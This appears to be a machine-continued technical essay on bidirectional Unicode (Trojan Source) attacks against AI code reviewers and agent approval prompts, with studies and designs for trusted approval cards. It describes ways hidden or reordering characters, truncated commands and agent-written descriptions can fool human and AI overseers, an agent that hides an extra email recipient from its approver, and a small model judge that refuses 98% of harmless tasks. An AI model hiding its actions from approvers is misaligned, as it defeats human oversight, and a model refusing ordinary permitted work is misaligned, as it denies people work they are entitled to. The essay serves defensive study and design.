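A model can interpret a program correctly and still fail to detect that people see a different one. To detect this, it has to notice the control and work out its effect on the line by following the bidirectional algorithm through its levels and reversals. A model can attempt this step by step, but one error changes the result, whereas ordinary display software does the calculation reliably.

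A model that overlooks the bidirectional control may still catch the attack from the code's logic. If a change is described as adding a new administrator check and the model finds that check inside a comment, it can report that the check never runs. Without the description, the same line could look like old code that a programmer had disabled and forgotten to delete. An AI reviewer therefore needs to know what a change is supposed to do.

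### Experiments with reordered text

In *Bad Characters* (2021), which preceded *Trojan Source*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested eight language systems, three of them commercial services from Google and Microsoft. The tasks included translation, detecting abusive comments and recognising emotions. They made up to five hidden changes to each text, using invisible characters, homoglyphs, bidi controls or characters that delete their neighbours on the screen. The text would look normal to a person, but the systems received the altered version.

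Reordering was among the most damaging changes. On 250 abusive sentences, it was one of three kinds of change that reduced the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75%. When a Facebook model translated 500 English sentences into French, reordering produced the translations that differed most from the references and slowed the model the most. The comparison is not quite fair, because each reordering added ten characters and each invisible-character change added only one.

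Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the tokenizers ignored them or that the training data had contained them. Reordering still disrupted IBM's classifier because it received the letters in the wrong order. A tokenizer that ignores bidi controls would keep them from reaching the model, so the model could not detect them in code review.

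Translation and moderation systems need to process text as it is displayed, because that is what people read, but a code reviewer needs to check the stored text, because that is what the computer runs. The most general defence in *Bad Characters* converts each text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. It stopped every reordering attack on the translation model but lowered the model's baseline translation score by 6.2%. In code review, the same defence would give an AI reviewer the misleading display that the attacker prepared for human reviewers.

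*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* applied the same four kinds of change to source code in December 2024. The researchers used 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises, each with a matching description, and asked three GPT models to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the code fitted the description. They altered each solution at five levels, so each model gave 1,500 answers for each kind of change. They counted "Yes" as correct because the code on the screen still matched the description.

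| "Yes" answers out of 1,500 | Unaltered | Reordered | Invisible characters | Deletions | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 1,500 | 656 | 819 | 510 | 1,064 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 1,500 | 496 | 866 | 287 | 1,038 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,500 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 10 |

The two older models generally got worse as the alterations increased. The June 2023 model answered "Yes" for 73% of the programs at the lowest level of reordering and 16% at the highest. GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, even at the lowest level.

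The researchers infer that GPT-4o has safeguards that detect special characters and reject the code, but they acknowledge that their design can't show why it answered "No". A model that couldn't read the code would have given the same answer as one that detected the characters. The perfect scores on unaltered code are no more informative, since a model that always answered "Yes" would have achieved them too. GPT-4o did just as badly with homoglyphs, which don't reorder text, so it was probably reacting to something more general than reordering.

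"No" was arguably the better answer for a code reviewer, because the stored code was scrambled and the researchers note that such changes can prevent a program from compiling. A Trojan Source program is harder to reject because its stored text is valid code, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o would have caught one.

### Have newer models overcome the weakness?

In a November 2026 test, invisible characters still badly disrupted Laya, a small model that assigns a text to one of several listed options, such as positive or negative (Khan and P, 2026, *Antares-Smaug*). The test used 566 artificial examples. With a zero-width space after every character, one version of Laya failed on 72% of the examples it had previously got right. Failures rose with the number of extra tokens.

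A single override adds only a few tokens, so it may disrupt a model's reading much less. But Laya only had to classify the text, which a model could do without detecting an override. An AI code reviewer that failed to detect the override would miss the warning sign.

Training Laya to resist planted instructions did not make it more resistant to Unicode tricks. Khan and P compared two versions of Laya, one trained on many more examples containing planted instructions. The extra examples reduced the success rate of newly worded instructions from 36.3% to 3.1%, but the average loss from a set of twelve Unicode tricks, including a right-to-left override, stayed at about 35%. Separate training that included some altered characters lowered the loss from character changes only slightly, from 25% to 20%.

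*Reverse CAPTCHA* tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, on trivia questions that contained hidden instructions. With no hint and no way to run code, the models followed the instructions in at most 1.1% of cases. A tool for running code raised this to at most 11%. With both the tool and an explanation of the hidden text, the most susceptible models followed nearly all the instructions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended to decode different kinds of invisible characters.

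These numbers measure obedience rather than detection, since a model may notice hidden text and sensibly ignore it. The experiment also used characters other than bidi controls. Still, it suggests that an AI reviewer should have both a tool for inspecting stored characters and explicit instructions to use it. The tool made much less difference when the model did not know what to look for.

The weakness with unusual characters has therefore persisted in at least some small models. It is still unknown whether the frontier models of 2026 share it, because none of these experiments asked one to review a working Trojan Source program. Developers could find out fairly easily, since garak, a tool for testing language models, already has checks based on *Bad Characters*, including bidi reordering. A good test would also need harmless Hebrew and Arabic files that contain bidi controls, because a reviewer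 that rejects every file with a control is no better than a simple search.

### A model judge against fixed rules

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* compared a language model with fixed rules as a safeguard for coding agents. The November 2026 test had 252 cases, of which 132 were attacks and 120 were harmless programming tasks. The model, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), read each proposed action and answered "block" or "allow". The researchers compared it with a simple list of text patterns and with their own deterministic checks, which are programs that examine files, commands and network connections by fixed rules.

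| Method | Attacks blocked, of 132 | Harmless tasks refused, of 120 | Archive and bidi attacks blocked, of 22 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 58 | 0 | 4 | 0.007 milliseconds |
| Deterministic checks | 124 | 0 | 18 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Small model as judge | 132 | 118 | 22 | 142 milliseconds |

The model blocked every attack, but it also refused 98.3% of the harmless actions. It allowed only two of the 252 actions, so its perfect score is almost no evidence that it recognised a bidi control or any other attack.

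The deterministic checks blocked 93.9% of the attacks with no false alarms. The paper gives no separate result for Trojan Source, which it groups with malicious archives and disguised files. The checks missed four attacks in that group: a program disguised as a Python file and three documents containing active scripts. They must therefore have blocked any bidi cases, although the paper doesn't give their number.

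The researchers wrote both the checks and the test cases, which may have favoured the checks. After they saw which attacks the checks missed, they added five rules, and the checks then blocked all 132 attacks. The earlier result is the better guide to how the checks would handle new attacks. The checks raised no false alarms, but the paper describes its harmless cases as ordinary programming work and does not mention right-to-left text. The checks reject embeddings, overrides and isolates in source and configuration files, so they would reject a Hebrew comment that needs one of these controls.

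A four-billion-parameter model given a one-line choice does not represent frontier models, which the researchers expect to refuse far less harmless work. They object more to letting any model make the final decision, because its accuracy is an average over past cases and doesn't guarantee that it will be right about the next one. A delay of a seventh of a second matters less in code review, where a person can easily wait, than for an agent that takes hundreds of small actions.

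The researchers also tried a combination in which the model gave advice and the deterministic checks made the decision. It blocked every attack and refused no harmless work, but the model's advice could not have improved the result because by then the checks already blocked every attack in the test. A fairer trial would use attacks that the checks had missed.

### Dividing the work

Finding bidi controls is a job for a scanner, which gives the same answer every time and does not depend on a tokenizer. The scanner has to examine the original file before other software cleans it. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* recommends normalising text before a model reads it, which should make the code easier to understand, but normalising before scanning would remove the controls the scanner needs to find.

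Deciding whether a control belongs in the file takes judgement. A scanner can report an isolate in a Hebrew comment but cannot determine whether the comment makes sense or needs the isolate. A model that reads Hebrew could explain the comment to a reviewer who doesn't. It can also compare the program's actual behaviour with the stated purpose of the change, which a character scanner cannot do.

The scanner should pass its findings to the model as visible text, with the name, code point and location of each control. The model then doesn't have to recognise a rare token, and the human reviewer can check the same list. Asking the model to explain its answer, as the GPT study recommends, would help distinguish a justified objection from a general refusal of anything unusual.

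The model should not be able to dismiss the scanner's findings, because it also reads text written by the person whose change is under review. In Khan and P's test, the original Laya model accepted a wrong answer in 62.5% of the cases it had otherwise got right when the text falsely claimed that a reviewer, several annotators or the customer had already confirmed that answer. Larger models may be harder to mislead, but a contributor could just as easily write a comment claiming that an override is necessary. The model can recommend an exception, but approval should come from a person or from a project rule that contributors cannot change.

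## How should oversight interfaces display such text?

Software that finds a bidi control in text awaiting review can remove the control, escape it, highlight it, refuse the text, or show the stored and displayed forms side by side. The best choice depends on what the reviewer is checking. Someone approving a command needs to see the order the computer will follow, while someone reading a Hebrew sentence needs the order its writer intended. In approval prompts, showing every character accurately achieves little if the agent chose the words.

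### Five ways to show the same line

Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a file whose stored name consists of a right-to-left override, the letters a, b and c, and a closing character. An ordinary screen shows the name as "cba". The computer treats this five-character name as different from plain "abc" and plain "cba", so one folder could contain all three files.

| Option | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer gains | What an Arabic or Hebrew reader loses | Does the record match what ran? |
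|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | abc | Letters in stored order, but no warning | The controls that keep mixed text in order | Only if the computer also uses the cleaned text |
| Escape | [U+202E]abc[U+202C] | The stored order, and the name and place of each control | The intended order of text that needs the controls | Yes, if only the display changes |
| Highlight | cba, with a mark at each control | The place of each control | Very little, apart from some clutter | Yes |
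| Refuse | An error message | Protection without having to judge the text | Any text that needs a control | Nothing ran |
| Side by side | [U+202E]abc[U+202C] next to cba | Both orders at once | Only space and time | Yes, if the computer uses the stored form |

Removal is the riskiest choice here. If the software cleans only the copy on the screen, the person approves deleting "abc" but the computer deletes the five-character file. If the software also cleans the command, the computer deletes "abc", which the agent never asked to delete. Removal works better for text that people only read, such as an English chat answer, as long as the log keeps the original.

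Escaping shows exactly which file the command names, provided the notation is unambiguous. Someone could put the visible characters "[U+202E]" in a filename, and a carelessly designed prompt would show that name and one containing a real override identically. The interface also needs a way to copy the original text, because a command pasted with the escapes in it would name a different file.

Ignoring the effect of directional controls can mislead Arabic and Hebrew readers. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic string that begins with "YouTube", ends with "Google" and means that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. An invisible embedding makes the sentence run from right to left. If an editor shows the embedding as a visible marker but doesn't apply it, the company names swap places and an Arabic reader sees the opposite claim.

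Highlighting avoids this error because the control keeps working, but the file name still appears as "cba". Keeping the displayed order is therefore a poor choice for file names, though it is reasonable for sentences.

Refusing text that contains bidirectional controls is the least work for the reviewer, but in a Hebrew project it blocks legitimate sentences. The log should keep the refused text in escaped form so investigators can see what the agent tried to do.

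A side-by-side display of the rendered and stored text gives the most information, but only if it shows the control characters in the stored text as visible escapes. Otherwise the bidirectional algorithm rearranges both copies in the same way. The escapes matter even more with an isolate, since "abc" then looks the same in both copies. The display also takes up room in a small terminal window, and a hurried reader may look only at the more familiar version.

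Escaping is therefore the best default for commands, file names and web addresses. Arabic and Hebrew prose should keep its display order, with control characters highlighted. When text mixes the two, as in a command that contains a Hebrew file name, showing both the escaped and highlighted forms is worth the space. These preferences are based on what each display reveals, not on trials with reviewers.

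### Ordering code token by token

Almost every line of source code in a Hebrew or Arabic project has to keep names and comments readable while showing the program's parts in the order the compiler reads them. In their 2022 proposal, Davis and colleagues first considered replacing each control with a visible "chit", a small label with a code point or abbreviation and an explanation that appears on hover. The editor would treat the chit as a neutral character, so the control could no longer rearrange the line.

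They found that chits, which are visible labels for invisible characters, were not enough. Some misleading lines contain no invisible characters, so there is nothing to label. In other lines, the programmer has added directional marks to fix the display, and labelling those marks breaks it again. In one line of Rust, code-point labels made the program hard to read and put a Hebrew comment in the wrong order. An online editor that showed the marks as neutral dots also undid the fix. Syntax colouring doesn't reveal when two strings have swapped places, because both have the same colour, and some readers are colour-blind.

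Davis and colleagues proposed arranging the line by its tokens instead. A token here is a unit of code, such as a name, number or operator, rather than the kind of token a language model processes. Under their three draft principles, the display should never split a token, should show tokens in stored order, and should put the marks that open and close a string or comment at its two ends.

Unicode Technical Standard 55, which the Unicode Consortium last revised in January 2024, gives a procedure for applying these principles. The editor first divides each line into "atoms", the pieces it must not split. A name or number is one atom. A string is three atoms: the opening quotation mark, the contents and the closing quotation mark.

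The editor then lays out the atoms in one direction throughout the document, usually left to right. Finally, it runs the bidirectional algorithm separately inside each atom. Numbers always run left to right, while the contents of a comment take their direction from the first strong character, so a Hebrew comment reads as its writer intended.

An example from the 2022 proposal shows the effect. Capital letters again stand for Hebrew ones, which read from right to left.

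| | Line of code |
|---|---|
| Stored order | s = ABC-100; |
| Ordinary display | s = 100-CBA; |
| Atom-by-atom display | s = CBA-100; |

The compiler subtracts 100 from the variable. In the ordinary display, the line appears to subtract the variable from 100, even though it contains no bidi control. With atoms, the subtraction appears in the right order and the Hebrew name is still legible.

The standard defines the result as if the editor had wrapped each atom in its own isolate. If an atom contains unclosed isolates, the calculation adds the missing closing characters and then one more to close the wrapper. A control inside a string therefore cannot move the closing quotation mark or the code after it. The editor doesn't add any of these characters to the file. On a web page, the editor can get the same effect by setting the direction of the HTML element around each atom, and software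 that colours code has often created those elements already.

The standard rejects treating every character as an atom and showing the whole file in stored order, because this makes right-to-left text illegible or even false. In its example, an Arabic string forced into left-to-right order looks like a badly drawn "welcome", but the program would print "forbidden father".

Atoms protect the structure of a program but not the meaning of every string. A string that contains the a, b, c line still displays as "cba" between its quotation marks, because the override applies inside its atom. If the string is a file name, the reviewer needs to know about the override.

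The standard therefore recommends an option to show invisible characters while keeping their effect. Common characters such as directional marks get small, light symbols. The stronger controls get prominent abbreviations, such as "RLO" for a right-to-left override, because most people wouldn't recognize a character from its code point. Users should be able to turn off some symbols and keep others.

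A string may contain text in another computer language, such as a search pattern, structured data or part of a web page, and that text has its own order. The editor has to recognise the inner language and arrange its parts as well. An approval prompt has to do the same when a shell command contains a short Python program, since a prompt that parses only shell syntax would treat the program as one long string.

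Line breaks can also mislead. Unicode has several characters that start a new line on the screen, and some programming languages recognise only a few of them. A security check may then appear on its own line while the compiler treats it as part of the comment above. Under the standard, editors should display every kind of break but follow the language's rules about where the comment ends, so that the check is coloured as part of the comment.

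The standard argues against banning raw controls from source code. If a programmer replaces the embedding in the YouTube string with an escape sequence, the program prints the correct sentence, but its source code appears to say the opposite. The standard describes the real character, shown with a visible sign, as more reliable. This argument is strong for an Arabic-language project but weak where nobody writes right-to-left text.

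Terminals and emailed patches lack information about where a program's tokens begin and end, so they can't arrange atoms. For these cases, the standard describes a tool that rewrites the file, removing unnecessary directional marks and inserting the ones that make the code display correctly as plain text. A project can require this conversion for every change, but only if its programming language allows such marks between tokens.

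Microsoft's editors show that atom ordering is practical. According to the standard, Visual Studio uses it, as does Visual Studio Code from version 1.66 onwards. Both depart from the standard by always giving comments a left-to-right direction, which may leave some Hebrew comments in an awkward order.

### What you see is what you sign

A code editor displays the code that the compiler will receive, but an approval prompt may display only the agent's description of what it wants to do. If that description is false, escaping every invisible character in it will not correct it.

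Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, borrows a rule from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the signer's screen to match the data that the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise digital payments, follow the rule by sending the payment details from a protected chip straight to a screen, so malicious software on the user's computer cannot alter them on the way.

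Agents are a harder case because the component that describes the action may be under attack. The action can also be difficult to explain. A payment can be described by its amount and recipient, but a shell command may be encoded or may start a script whose effects are defined in another file.

Weng calls the goal Consent Integrity and gives it four conditions:

- Trusted software writes the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
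- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as a network address or an attempt to read passwords.
- The agent cannot draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it.
- An approval is valid only for the exact action that the person approved.

No software can explain every command, so Weng also defines a weaker version that someone could build. The software must label whatever it can't analyse as "uninspectable" and never present it as safe.

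Even when trusted software displays the real command, a terminal may rearrange the text if the software doesn't escape bidi controls. A reliable prompt therefore needs both trusted rendering, so the agent can't write the description, and escaping, so the command's own characters can't change how it looks.

Weng built a prototype that analyses commands and tested it on two public collections. One of them, GTFOBins, lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and yielded 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of these pass without prompting anyone. It flagged the rest, 405 for a specific danger and 792 as uninspectable.

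The other collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of these as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. The two percentages describe different sets of commands and can't be added together, but both depend on the same list. Every abusive command that passed unflagged used a trusted program. A shorter list would let fewer abusive commands through but interrupt people more often.

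Better analysis can help somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more dangerous actions, such as writing to system files, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Even so, a warning that appears on almost nine out of ten ordinary commands would be useless.

Bidi controls are the easy part of this problem. Software can determine with certainty whether a command contains one, and ordinary English commands almost never do. An approval prompt can escape every control without adding interruptions, so developers have no reason to wait for a solution to the harder problem before doing this.

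The prototype has large gaps. Weng did not build the protected channel for the prompt or the software that would intercept every action, but assumed both. None of the prototype's eight attack categories involves bidi controls. Weng also leaves open whether people would understand an accurate description.

### A card that the agent does not write

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a more complete system called Agent Step-Up. The agent sends each proposed action to a gateway, a server the agent cannot control. The gateway stores the action and makes an approval card from it, which appears on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a short digital fingerprint of the stored action, and the gateway carries out that stored action.

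The card follows six rules:

- It puts text values in quotation marks and states each value's type, so that the word "true" cannot pass for the logical value true.
- It escapes and flags every character outside a list of permitted printable ones. It replaces a run of blank characters with a marker that gives their number, and it shortens long values with a warning and a button to expand them.
- It keeps names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix, so that they can't imitate the card's own headings.
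- It lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title.
- It flags commands that pass code directly to a program such as Python.
- It folds away the agent's explanation and labels it untrusted.

For the file in the deletion example, such a card would show the override and its closing character as escapes, with "abc" between them. A list of permitted characters is stricter than a list of forbidden ones because it also catches invisible characters the developers don't know about. If the list permits only unaccented Latin letters, right-to-left readers will see a Hebrew file name as a row of code points. If it also permits Hebrew letters, the name stays legible, but the ordinary bidirectional rules may still rearrange the name and any numbers in it. Putting each value on its own line, as this card does, at least stops one value from rearranging the next.

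The design also ensures that the record matches what ran, because the card, the signature and the action all come from the same stored copy. If the agent submits altered details after the approval, the gateway refuses them. Many existing systems lack this protection. In four of the eight approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could measure, someone could change the action after a person had approved it, so even an accurate display would not guarantee that the approved action ran.

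The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of an unrelated option to approve similar actions in advance. However, no experiment let an attacker control the computer's display, which is the danger a separate device guards against. For most developers, trusted software on the same computer would be a sensible first step.

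### What agent software shows now

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, which are software packages for building and running agents. They ran nine and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Only OpenClaw shipped an approval card that escapes invisible characters and limits how much it shows. The other runtimes generally leave the display to whoever builds the final product, so a product built on one of them may still handle these characters well. The audit did not cover the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

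OpenClaw added the protection because zero-width characters could disguise the command under review, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, the record of the code change. The prompt now shows these characters as visible escapes. The record refers to invisible "format characters" in general. Unicode puts bidi controls in that category, so a fix that covers the whole category will also show them as escapes.

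The limit on length also created a danger. GitLab's July advisory, *OpenClaw* (2026), explains that the prompt could shorten a very long command while OpenClaw kept the full version to run, so a person could see a harmless beginning and approve the command without seeing its harmful end. The audit judged that the card in a later version, 2026.10.3, resisted hidden text. A prompt that shortens a command should at least show that it has done so, and it should not accept an approval until the person has been able to see the rest.

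Kodathala and colleagues also tested the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which lets a tool's server send the user a question. They sent a message containing hundreds of blank characters and one right-to-left override, and the protocol's Python software delivered every character unchanged. This is direct evidence that a bidi control can be delivered intact, but whether it misleads the user depends on the program that displays the question. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to a separate web page.

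Anthropic (2026) made three related changes to Claude Code in October, and each uses a different one of the five options or a different form of it:

| Date | Change | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Skills (reusable instructions) and custom commands reject a built-in shell command that contains raw control characters, and the error shows where they are | Refuse, with the location |
| 14 October | Claude Code no longer offers a skill or command whose file or folder name contains hidden or direction-changing characters until someone renames it | Refuse |
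| 26 October | Output in JSON, a format that other programs read, contains visible escapes in place of Unicode format characters | Escape |

The JSON change is a good model for logs because a person who opens the file sees the escapes, while a program that reads it recovers exactly the original characters. The rule on names is strict, but renaming a file is a small burden compared with rewriting a Hebrew sentence. The rule for shell commands may not apply to bidi controls, because Unicode classifies them as format characters, not control characters.

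In October, Anthropic also began letting developers of Claude Code extensions mark text as right-to-left, which makes it appear in that direction on Windows and in Visual Studio Code's terminal. The setting applies to text that an extension displays, not to the commands in approval prompts.

None of these changes determines how the approval dialog displays a bidi control in an ordinary command. In the flaw that Ishikawa described in August, padding hid part of a command from that dialog. The same release fixed another flaw that could hide parts of specially written commands from the automatic permission checks. Developers therefore have to make sure that both the person and the automatic check receive the whole command.

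### Do approvers decide better with a trusted card?

Some agents now send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 models from nine companies to compare the agent's own description with the trusted card. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, and had to approve only what the user had asked for. They collected 6,120 decisions, including some from a version of the card without the agent's explanation.

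| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when shown the card, which listed both addresses in its title.

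The size of the improvement partly reflects how the test worked. In several kinds of attack, the agent's description contained no sign of anything wrong, so no approver could have caught them. The models did well when the description contained a clue. They refused 96% of the attacks that used look-alike web addresses, because the description repeated the suspicious address. The main lesson is that an approver needs the facts of the action, which the card supplies.

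In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the models' stated reason was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of a report. The researchers had filled the emails and files with labels such as "<report placeholder>" to avoid using real messages, and the card showed these labels but the agent's description did not. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. In real use, a card that shows more detail could still cause needless refusals if the details look strange to the approver.

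The researchers also wrote simple programs to imitate human approvers, and ran them on attacks in which the agent lied about its action. The card cut successful attacks from 54% to 3% for a program that compared the request with the user's task. It made no difference for a program that believed any visible explanation from the agent, but when the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5%. Removing the explanation hardly changed the decisions of the 15 language models. Real people may behave like any of these, so leaving the explanation out is the cautious choice, and collapsing it is the next best.

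The study had no human subjects. A language model is a poor substitute for a person in a test of display, because it reads the stored text rather than the rendered display. An experiment on people would have to vary what the screen shows, for example by giving some participants a raw override character and others an escaped one.

None of the 23 attacks tested a bidi control by itself, so the 98% figure is not a detection rate for reordered text. The researchers count reordering as hidden text, but the three hidden-text attacks in the model test used ordinary spaces, blank symbols or tabs. The models caught all three on the card, which supports marking and counting blank characters.
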